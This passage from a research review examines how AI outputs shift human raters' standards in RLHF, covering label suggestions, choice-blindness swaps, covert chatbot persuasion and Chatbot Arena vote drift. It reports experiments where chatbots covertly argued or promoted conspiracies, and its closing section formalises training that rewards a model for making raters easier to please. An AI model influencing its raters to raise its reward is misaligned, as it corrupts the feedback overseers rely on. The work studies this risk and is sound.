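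There is no independent answer key to show whether the new labels were better. Human labels had been the standard for judging the model, but the model's suggestions had now influenced them. Grading a Go professional with the engine she studies raises the same problem, though here the influence took only minutes. Agreement between workers can't show that the labels improved either, because the workers all saw the same suggestions. All five workers applied 38% of GPT-4's labels when the interface highlighted suggestions in advance, up from 8% without help.

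Schroeder and colleagues did not later give the workers new excerpts without suggestions. Their results therefore don't show whether the workers had adopted GPT-4's standard for what counts as, say, a data-based decision, or would have gone back to their own once the suggestions stopped.

A larger experiment did look for an effect on later items and found none. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven suggestions were the same for everyone, and four contained an error.

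Workers who began with three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than workers who began with three right ones, and no more likely to reject correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have held firm opinions about AI, or may have checked each table afresh. Some workers may also have missed the early errors, in which case those errors wouldn't have reduced their trust. Workers caught about 82% of garbled figures overall, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

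These results are good evidence that three bad suggestions don't change how people treat the next seven. They are weaker evidence about a lasting change of standard, because the experiment varied only how reliable the AI looked. Each table had a correct answer, and the rules for finding it were on the screen. The exposure was also very short. In the face experiment, participants' judgments had barely shifted after 50 sets but had shifted a lot after 300, so a test that stopped after three sets would have missed that effect too.

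Workers' existing attitudes toward AI mattered more than the early suggestions. About half of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those in this group who viewed it favorably accepted more wrong figures. Workers also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value. Some of the approval a developer collects may therefore come from raters who disagree but don't think saying so is worth the effort.

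### Teaching raters a rule and swapping their choices

Researchers can also influence raters directly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a training method assumes. Participants compared two short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People can sensibly compare paths by at least two rules:

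$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, and $V^*(s)$ is the best total score still available from position $s$. Partial return counts only the points gained along the path, while regret counts the points lost compared with perfect play. The preferred path is the one with the higher partial return or, when paths are compared by regret, the lower regret.

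Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, so the best available total is 40. One path goes three moves straight towards the destination. It scores −3 and leaves 43 points available, so its regret is zero. A second path goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. It scores −2 but leaves only 37 points available, so its regret is 5. A rater who judges by partial return prefers the detour, while one who judges by regret prefers the direct path.

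All participants learned the same scoring system, so their aims were fixed. The researchers changed only what participants looked at when comparing two paths. This still changed the participants' standard, because they weighed different features.

The strongest method was to display each path's partial return (39 participants) or regret (43 participants) beside it. Compared with 42 participants who saw neither, both groups moved clearly towards the displayed measure (p < 0.01) without being told to use it. A model that includes an unrequested quality score with its answer might have a similar effect on a rater.

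Teaching a rule also worked, and a follow-up tested whether the lesson transferred to a different game. Participants learned a rule with the delivery vehicle, then compared paths in a game with a spaceship and new scoring. Those who had learned partial return kept using it (p < 0.01). The choices of those who had learned regret fitted that rule no better than an untaught group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them, and that untaught people's choices were already fairly close to the rule.

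Rewording the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). A question about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third rule pushed people towards regret as well.

Each group in the teaching and wording experiments had only nine or ten people. Each person made dozens of choices, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

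Making feedback fit the assumed formula better did not always improve training results. When people learned to judge the delivery vehicle by regret, the reward functions fitted to their choices more often led to near-perfect driving. When they learned to judge it by partial return, their choices fitted the formula better than before, but the resulting reward functions did comparatively badly. A developer who influences raters in this way therefore can't judge success by how well their choices fit the formula.

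In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their recorded choice. The method comes from earlier research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they received something other than what they chose. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, workers were shown the selected answer on a new page and asked why it was better. Four times per worker, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

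Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One of them had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When asked to justify the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The participants' written reasons don't support the conclusion that raters have no real preferences. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the reasons described the answer the participant had originally chosen, and in 21% they described the substituted one. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". Some participants presumably remembered their choice and either didn't read the page carefully or didn't bother to object. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick when a final questionnaire asked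 about it.

The page also made the swap hard to detect because it showed only one answer, without its letter or the alternative. The 91% figure suggests that raters are unreliable at recognizing their own recent judgments. It doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because ordinary rating platforms don't swap answers after a choice. But if a rater may not notice that her choice was changed less than a minute earlier, a developer can't expect her to notice that her standard has drifted over six months.

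Wu did not test whether people who defended a swapped answer later preferred similar answers, but earlier research that Wu cites found similar effects. People who chose between two faces and were then handed the wrong photograph favored that face in later choices, and voters changed their voting intentions after researchers secretly reversed their survey answers. If the same happens with chatbot answers, justifying a choice they didn't make could change raters' standards.

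To estimate how much damage altered labels would do, Wu also trained reward models on a public preference dataset with some of its labels reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy on untouched test pairs by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. The average gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Reversing labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing them on the clearest 30%.

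A change in raters' standards would probably also affect close pairs first, since a small change in how much raters weigh each quality can reverse only a narrow preference. But it would reverse them in a consistent direction, so a reward model could learn the new standard well instead of losing information as it does with random reversals. The model might then score very well on the usual accuracy check, because the test labels would come from the same raters.

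### Open and covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether people pick up a chatbot's view when it slips an argument into ordinary conversations for weeks. The participants, 3,160 registered voters in three US states, first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

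Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

Part of the explanation is that the covert arguments seldom came up. Basic income appeared in only 3.4% of the conversations in that group, and 40% of its members never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even for people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice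 as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Brevity probably weakened the argument too, since the sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

These results count against the idea that any exposure to a model gradually weakens a person's own views. They are less reassuring about raters. A voter who asks a chatbot about dinner is not thinking about basic income, but a rater is paid to think about the quality of every answer she reads. She therefore sees the model's style often and pays attention to it, like the participants in the face experiment. However, the answers don't usually contain arguments for their style, and a person who rates essays for a living may hold firmer opinions than someone judging faces for half a second.

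A side experiment by Velez and colleagues falls between the two kinds of persuasion, because the chatbot did not say it was trying to persuade anyone, but participants were paying attention to the subject. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. Participants who heard the favourable version became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original.

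Other experiments also found that such effects can last for weeks but need not be permanent. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, whereas conversations meant to strengthen those beliefs had no such effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbot could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and a later correction reversed the belief it had induced. One would expect a correction to reverse a change in factual belief, but a change in what someone values might be harder to undo because there may be no fact to correct.

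Costello and colleagues also found that participants rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it, and trusted AI more afterwards. If these participants had been raters, they would have scored the misleading conversations higher.

### Anchoring on one item and lasting changes of standard

A person who sees a suggested answer before giving her own tends to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. It can have a large effect on the verdict in front of her and none on the next one. Write $v_i$ for a rater's approval of item $i$. Anchoring is then the difference

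$$P(v_i \mid \text{model's verdict on } i \text{ shown}) - P(v_i \mid \text{model's verdict on } i \text{ hidden})$$

A lasting change of standard shows up on a new item $j$, with the model's verdict on it hidden from everybody:

$$P(v_j \mid \text{earlier exposure}) - P(v_j \mid \text{no earlier exposure})$$

A developer can remove anchoring by hiding the model's suggestions, but this doesn't reverse a change that has already happened in a rater's standards. Chen and colleagues tested for a contrast effect between two answers on the same screen in Chatbot Arena. That effect would also disappear when the rater saw the next pair.

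The experiments differ in whether they measured the second quantity at all, and in how long they waited.

| Experiment | Change on new judgments, without the model's answer in view | Longest delay tested |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues, chess concepts | Yes, in four grandmasters | After a fixed study period |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces and dots | Yes, towards both errors and correct answers | Until the next trial |
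| Glickman and Sharot, generated pictures | Yes | A round of choices straight afterwards |
| Schroeder and colleagues, suggested labels | Not tested | None |
| Beck and colleagues, early errors | Not tested; no effect on later items with suggestions in view | The next seven tables |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, taught rules | Yes for one rule in a new game, no for the other | Same study |
| Wu, swapped choices | Not tested | None |
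| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Very small | End of the eight weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Yes, in opinion | Three weeks |

Glickman and Sharot provide the clearest evidence that a machine's output can change how people judge new cases, because their participants answered before seeing the output and the researchers knew the correct answers. Their experiments don't show that the change outlasts the session. The social media test found a change that lasted for weeks, but it was in people's opinion about a topic, not their standard for judging answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's standard and saw one version of it transfer to a new task, but they made the change by teaching the standard. Schroeder and colleagues report the largest change in actual labels, though anchoring could explain all of it.

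No experiment in this section had raters judge one model's answers for months and then tested them on answers from another source, the combination that matters most for training. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning new raters to one of two models with different styles. After several months, both groups would judge the same answers from a third model. If each group favoured answers like its own model's, their feedback would be endogenous, meaning that the model they rated had shaped the standards they used to judge it.

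## Ratings of the same items repeated over time

If ratings of an unchanged item shift over time, either the raters or the rating conditions have changed. A developer can therefore watch for changing standards by having people repeatedly rate a frozen reference, an item or model that stays the same. The largest set of such ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, where the public voted on unchanged models for more than a year. These ratings cover a much longer period than most of the experiments, but nobody controlled what the voters had seen.

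### How often people change their answers anyway

People contradict themselves even when no AI is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a donated kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

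These people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient. Someone who departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time will contradict herself in 32% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). So if a rater prefers one of two responses of similar quality in January and the other in June, that alone is weak evidence that her standard has changed.

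Some of the changes looked less random. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature in each session, and estimates from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.12). The people who gave the most consistent answers also came to rely on fewer features. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and it isn't possible to tell which from their choices alone. Either way, their weights changed without any model to learn from, so when new raters' weights shift over the first few sessions, the model they rate may not be the only cause.

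In three of four tests, a model trained on one session's answers from the 153 least consistent people also got worse at predicting their later answers as the number of answers in between increased. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's weights changed a great deal over time. That result is weaker than it looks, because their measure adds up the changes between sessions and so can only grow, and because 60 inconsistent answers give a poor estimate of eight weights.

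Random inconsistency makes individual votes unreliable, but it should average out over hundreds of thousands of them. A steady change in one direction therefore needs another explanation.

### Votes on unchanged chatbots

Chen and colleagues found such a change in Chatbot Arena's public log, in the share of votes that rejected both answers as bad. They used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only pairs in which both models were fixed. A model counted as fixed if it was a dated version that the vendor published as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or if its developer had publicly released a single set of weights. They excluded names such as gemini-pro, which a vendor could reassign to a newer model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

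An average over all these votes could mislead, because the site kept changing which pairs it showed. Suppose visitors reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair of models and 10% of the time for a strong pair. If the site starts to show the strong pair more often, the average falls although nobody's judgment has changed. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing each pair only with itself:

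$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$ accounts for how often visitors usually reject that pair, $t$ counts months since May 2023, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is everything else that affected the vote. $\beta$ is the monthly change in the rejection rate for the same two models, estimated at 1.71 percentage points (standard error 0.18), compared with an average rejection rate of 17.1%.

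A simpler comparison shows the same trend. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. Visitors rejected each pair more often in 2024, and the overall rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The estimate of 1.71 points a month mostly describes 2024, because visitors cast 92% of the votes that year and half the votes went to pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less. Multiplying it by fifteen months would therefore be wrong. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the rejection rate for the same pairs was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, the rate rose by 1.1 points a month. All three estimates show an increase, but its speed is less certain.

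Over the same period the models on the site got much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet visitors were no more satisfied, rejecting 20.6% of all pairs at the end compared with 19.4% at the beginning.

### Harder questions, altered models and a redesigned page

Something other than the voters could have changed, so Chen and colleagues repeated their estimate 28 ways to look for other causes. The rejection rate rose in all 28, by between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month.

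| Votes or method used | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Allowing for prompt language, content and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts with one question | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Pairs of models with downloadable weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Pairs of models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 | 0.16 |
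| Comparing votes only between major changes to the page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Comparing votes only between any changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Leaving out the final week | 1.56 | 0.17 |

Visitors may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. The log does not include the prompts, but a language model had tagged each one, using the same criteria throughout, for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Controlling for these tags hardly changed the result. The tags are crude, so prompts tagged as complex could still have become more complex over time. Among easy prompts, which have less room to get harder, about three-quarters of the rise remained.

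Chen and colleagues also calculated how prompt features missing from the log might affect the trend. The recorded features explained about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair. If the recorded and unrecorded features together could explain 10%, and the unrecorded ones distorted the trend in proportion, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month. Harder questions could account for part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

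A fixed model can also behave differently if its operator gives it new hidden instructions or a tighter length limit. Chen and colleagues checked for this by tracking the length of answers from 40 models, and only eight were clearly stable. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by about 6% a month, while those from claude-3-opus shrank by about 3%. Different prompts could also have caused these changes in length. Visitors also rejected pairs of stable models more often over time, although only 42,103 votes went to such pairs.

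The website's programmers changed the voting page 56 times, but the rejection rate jumped no more on the dates of the eleven major changes than on arbitrary dates. One odd episode came on 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log and just after a new top-rated model had appeared. Daily traffic rose by almost 30%, and the rejection rate for the same pairs jumped by about 9 points. Chen and colleagues don't establish what happened, but most of the trend remains when that week is excluded.

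### Returning voters and newcomers

New people joining can't be the whole reason the crowd became harsher, because individual voters also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves using the log's code for each voter, which is derived from a network address. Among 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, the rejection rate for the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. In 3,437 cases where votes on the same pair under one code were more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points (standard error 0.68).

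Newcomers also became harsher. When only each voter's first recorded vote is counted, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair. Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to do so than newcomers in May 2023, about two-thirds of the rise among all voters. Voting on Chatbot Arena can't have taught these people a higher standard, so they would have brought it with them, perhaps from using other chatbots.

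The codes identify network addresses, not people, so colleagues in one office may share a code, and a regular voter on a new network looks like a newcomer. The second problem is probably minor. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were only 2.56 points more likely to reject a pair than the rest, so mistaking regular voters for newcomers would explain little of the 11.6 points.

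If this pattern holds for paid raters, a developer could not recover the standards of 2023 by hiring people who had never rated a model, because they would already have the standards common when they were hired.

These results fit the idea of endogenous feedback only loosely. Voters probably did not raise their standards because of gpt-4-0613 itself. If their standards did rise, the newer models people were using elsewhere are a more likely cause, and the votes on those newer models would then be the ones that depend on the models being judged. Because the old models did not change, the votes on them show how far the voters' standards had moved.

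### Correcting one model's ratings with votes on the others

Eighteen fixed models had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For 17 of them, visitors rejected the model's pairs significantly more often over time, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

Chen and colleagues tested whether votes on other models could correct this. For each model $m$, they set aside every pair that included it and used the remaining pairs to estimate how far the rejection rate in each month stood above its starting level. They then subtracted that estimate from the votes on $m$'s own pairs:

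$$\text{BothBad}^{\text{adjusted}}_{ipt} = \text{BothBad}_{ipt} - \hat{\gamma}_t^{(-m)}$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_t^{(-m)}$ is the estimate for month $t$ from pairs that don't include $m$. Suppose visitors rejected a model's pairs 15% of the time in January and 22% in May, while the rate for all other pairs rose by 6 points. The adjusted rise is 1 point, which is the only part of the increase that might be due to the model itself.

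The adjustment reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Each model's correction excluded its own votes, so the result shows that most of the change was common to all the models. The rise was about the same size for weak, middling and strong pairs, which probably helped because the method subtracts the same number of points from each.

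Subtracting the change common to all the pairs works as a correction whatever caused that change, so it does not show that the voters caused it. If people had asked every model harder questions, or if a new page had made the "both are bad" button easier to notice, the subtraction would have removed those effects too, because they would also have been common to all the pairs. The case for a change in the voters depends on the separate checks on prompts, models, the page and the crowd.

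### Whether voters still ranked the models the same way

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. Chen and colleagues used a single strength rating for each model over the whole period. Among votes that chose an answer, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time. In 2024, the estimated trend in its win rate was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while the rejection rate rose by 1.91 points a month. The results are compatible with a total change in the win rate of at most about 2 points in either direction over the 2024 data.

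The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, once reaching 9.4 points below its May level, and then settled about 4 to 6 points below that level from December. This may not mean much, because the votes in those months were few and covered a small set of early models. But the change was larger than any in 2024, and it happened while many people were still getting used to chatbots. A fall like this could occur because voters became less able to tell the answers apart or because they began to value something else.

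The share could have stayed flat in 2024 even if voters had begun to weigh the features of an answer differently. Suppose the stronger model is accurate but blunt and the weaker one friendly but careless in half the pairs, and the reverse is true in the other half. If voters start to care more about accuracy, the stronger model will win more often in the first half and less often in the second, and its overall share may not change. The public log records the length of every answer, so researchers could look for such a change by testing, for instance, whether voters choosing between the same two models became less inclined to pick the longer answer.

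### Whether standards follow what people have recently seen

Chen and colleagues explain the rising bar with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference that combines all the similar things they have experienced. A simple version is

$$a_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,a_t + \lambda\,q_t$$

where $a_t$ is the reference, $q_t$ is the quality of the latest answer a person has read, and $\lambda$ is the weight of one new experience. Her opinion of an answer depends on how far its quality is above or below $a_t$. If most of the answers she reads are getting better, her reference rises, and an old model that writes as it always did seems worse.

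This explanation remains largely untested because nobody measured which chatbots the voters had used. The average strength of the models on Chatbot Arena rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well, including press coverage that overstated what the models could do, or boredom with the way chatbots write.

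The site chose almost at random which models each visitor saw, so Chen and colleagues could check whether people were harsher right after seeing a strong model. People were not harsher. When the better model in the previous pair was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of rejecting the next pair changed by −0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09).

This rules out fast but not slow adaptation. Across months, a rise of 100 points in the models' average strength went with a rise of about 7.3 points in the rejection rate. If adaptation caused all of that, one answer from a model 100 points stronger should raise the next rejection rate by $7.3\lambda$ points. For a voter whose reference reflects roughly the last 20 answers ($\lambda = 1/20$), the effect would be about 0.37 points, which the results exclude. For a voter whose reference reflects the last 200, it would be about 0.04 points,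 too small to detect even with this many votes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could read 200 answers within a month or two, so a slow-moving reference could still have risen considerably over the period.

The votes also don't show whether voters had raised their threshold or were reading more closely, which matters for judging whether they had improved. If they were catching real errors they used to miss, the change would be informed, because somebody could confirm the errors without asking a model. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two explanations. They also propose an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker AI and then judge the same saved answers, both by choosing between them and by marking each as acceptable or not.

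Later votes could test the theory too, because it predicts that raters' standards will keep rising as long as the models they use keep improving. Top scores on the site were still rising into 2026, according to a write-up by AI Engineer (2026) of a talk by Peter Gostev, and Arena, the company that now runs the site, reports more than 82 million votes in total. The site launched a new interface in May 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, and researchers would have to allow for that change.

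Listeners have behaved similarly when rating synthetic voices, usually on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) collected samples from 187 sources, mostly systems entered in contests since 2008, and had 304 new listeners rate them together. The new listeners mostly agreed with the earlier ones about which voices in each contest were better, with the old and new average scores correlating at 0.91 or higher. But they disagreed about how good the voices were, and in one contest the typical gap between a system's old and new score was as large as 0.77 points.

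Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, had listeners rate voices from a 2013 contest alongside modern ones, and the old voices scored a point lower than they had originally. The drop may be due to the comparison with modern voices in the test rather than to nine years of getting used to better voices. In later experiments by the same researchers, summarised in ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a voice's score depended on how good the other voices in the test were.

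*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) has the advantage that the same people rated the same item twice. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University scored six research ideas written by an AI and one taken from a published paper. Typically about three weeks later, they scored another selection of AI ideas and the same human idea, without having been told that it would return. The human idea's score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The weights the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

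This rise is the opposite of the change in Chatbot Arena, but adaptation-level theory would predict both. The scientists thought the AI ideas were much weaker than the human one, so reading a dozen of them should have lowered the standard they judged by and made the human idea look better. Familiarity with the idea or the questionnaire would also raise the rating, and the interval includes no change.

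Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of scores to tune an AI judge, which then chose the AI ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting that rise leaves −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). They conclude that the gain from tuning was temporary, but the interval is too wide to support that, since it includes the entire 0.29-point gain. The correction is very imprecise because each scientist rated only one unchanged idea, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that a single person's score had to move by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed the noise.

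People may also raise their expectations within minutes as they watch an AI learn. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suggest that this happened when 50 people trained AI players in three simple video games by continuously scoring the players' behaviour, for five minutes in one game and ten in each of the others. A trainer might at first reward a treasure hunter for wandering around and later expect it to go straight to the treasure. As evidence, they show that trainers gave very different scores to clips that looked almost identical but came from different times in a session.

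This evidence is quite indirect. Inattention would produce the same plots, and so would a trainer with a constant standard who remembers what has already happened. Such a trainer could score two three-frame clips differently even though they look the same, because searching a corner is useful the first time and a waste of time the second. The training results provide a better clue. Ji and Chen turned the scores into comparisons between clips from the same five seconds. With the 15 trainers who had done best on cognitive tests, AI players trained on these comparisons did better than players trained on the raw scores, and the advantage shrank when the comparisons could span the whole session. Scores given seconds apart were evidently easier to compare than scores given minutes apart. A changing standard would explain that, but so would changes in a trainer's attention or use of the scale.

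### Why Go players' rankings changed

Go professionals raised their standards and also changed their preferences. Many came to prefer the early 3-3 invasion to moves they had once ranked far above it. Voters on Chatbot Arena in 2024 rejected more answers than before, but they chose the stronger model just as often.

The two groups may have learned different things. A professional who studies with an engine learns which of two moves the engine rates higher, and she can then try that move in a tournament. A person who has used a better chatbot learns that better answers are possible, which gives her a reason to reject two mediocre ones but doesn't help her decide which is worse. Professionals also study with engines for hours a day, while most visitors to Chatbot Arena vote a few times and leave. Nobody has tested either explanation.

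The contrast may also be partly due to how researchers measured the two changes. The Go evidence concerns particular moves, while the Chatbot Arena figure combines all kinds of questions and hundreds of pairs of models. Professionals probably preferred a champion's move to an amateur's about as often in 2018 as in 2015, even though their opinion of the 3-3 invasion had reversed. Raters could similarly have reversed their opinion of some feature of chatbot answers without much change in the combined figure.

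Go professionals may also have become harder to satisfy. Game records wouldn't show this, because a player has to choose a move even when she thinks all of them are bad.

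## Mathematical models of feedback that depends on the model

A rater who becomes harder to satisfy affects training differently from one who starts to prefer other answers, as a small calculation shows. In a second example, the rater learns from the model, and her standards and the model's answers can change a lot together while her ratings stay the same. The numbers in both examples are invented.

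### One rater and two answers

Suppose a rater marks each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness and for polish, and combines the marks with a weight $w$ on correctness:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{correctness} + (1 - w) \times \text{polish}$$

Answer A is accurate but clumsy, scoring 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for polish. Answer B reads well but has more mistakes, scoring 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for polish.

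| Weight on correctness | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred answer | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | A | Both |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | A | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | B | B only |

Raising the threshold makes both answers fail, but A still wins the comparison. This could explain why Arena's ranking stayed flat in 2024 even though Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected more and more answers.

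A change in the rater's weights changes her comparisons, and the reward model attributes that change to the answers. After the rater's weight moves to 0.5, the reward model learns that B is better. If the developer pools equal numbers of her old and new comparisons, the fitted scores correspond to a weight of roughly 0.6, which she never used.

The order of A and B reverses at $w = 2/3$, so a rater who starts at 0.7 would reverse their preference after only a slight change in weight. Most pairs are less sensitive. If B had scored 0.5 for polish, A would have ranked higher at either weight.

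A rater who is merely fooled can produce the same reversal. If she keeps her weight of 0.7 but B's confident tone leads her to rate its correctness at 0.6, B's score rises to 0.69 and B beats A.

### A rater and a model that move together

Now let the rater learn from the model. Write $s$ for the weight she puts on polish, which is $1 - w$ above, and $g$ for the weight that would serve her own aims best. After each round of training, the model sits a distance $b$ beyond her standard. She then moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards it. Outcomes that don't depend on the model, such as a customer complaining about an error, pull her back towards $g$ with strength $k$:

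$$s_{t+1} = s_t + ab - k(s_t - g)$$

Let $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.1$ and $g = 0.3$, and let her start at 0.3. Without outside correction ($k = 0$), she moves 0.02 a round. After two rounds her weight on polish is 0.34 and she prefers B to A. After ten it is 0.5. With $k = 0.5$ she stops where the two forces balance, at

$$s - g = \frac{ab}{k} = \frac{0.02}{0.5} = 0.04$$

That is still enough to reverse A and B, because they were so close, but it would leave most other pairs alone.

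The gap between rater and model is 0.1 in every round, whatever the value of $k$. If her satisfaction depends on how near the model comes to her current standard, she is as pleased in round ten as in round one, and her ratings don't show that her standard has moved. Weak correction is also hard to distinguish from none. With $k = 0.05$, her standard ends up 0.4 from $g$, but in the first ten rounds it moves 0.16, compared with 0.20 without correction.

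The same loop can describe learning. If the rater starts with a weight of 0.1 on polish, which is too low, the model's influence alone raises it to the best weight, 0.3, in ten rounds. This is an informed shift if somebody checks it. In the next round, her weight rises by the same amount and passes the best value, but her ratings look just as they did before.

In Go, $k$ is large for moves that lose games outright, because a professional who adopts one will find out quickly. It is smaller for subtle errors. A player would need over a thousand games to detect, from results alone, a change in opening play that lowers her chance of winning by 3 percentage points. For taste in prose, $k$ may be close to zero, because nothing goes wrong for a rater who comes to like smoother paragraphs.

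The loop requires a model that overshoots its training labels, as Glickman and Sharot's network did when it turned a 53% tendency in the labels into 65%. The penalty in RLHF for departing from a reference version of the model should limit this overshoot. If the reference is always the original model, the penalty grows as the rater and model move away from it, and $b$ shrinks. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that developers can instead use the previous round's model as the reference. The reference then moves too, and $b$ can stay the same indefinitely.

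### Drift that nobody optimises for and influence that training rewards

In the loop, training pushes the model towards the rater's current verdicts, and the change in her standard is a side effect. It would be more worrying if training favoured certain answers because they change her. Write $J(\pi, \theta)$ for the reward a model $\pi$ earns from a rater whose cognitive state is $\theta$, and let that state depend on the model. The effect on reward of a small change to the model then has two parts:

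$$\frac{dJ}{d\pi} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}}_{\text{better answers for the rater as she is}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\pi}}_{\text{a rater who is easier to please}}$$

Drift happens whenever $d\theta/d\pi$ isn't zero. Training rewards influence only if the training method follows the whole right-hand term.

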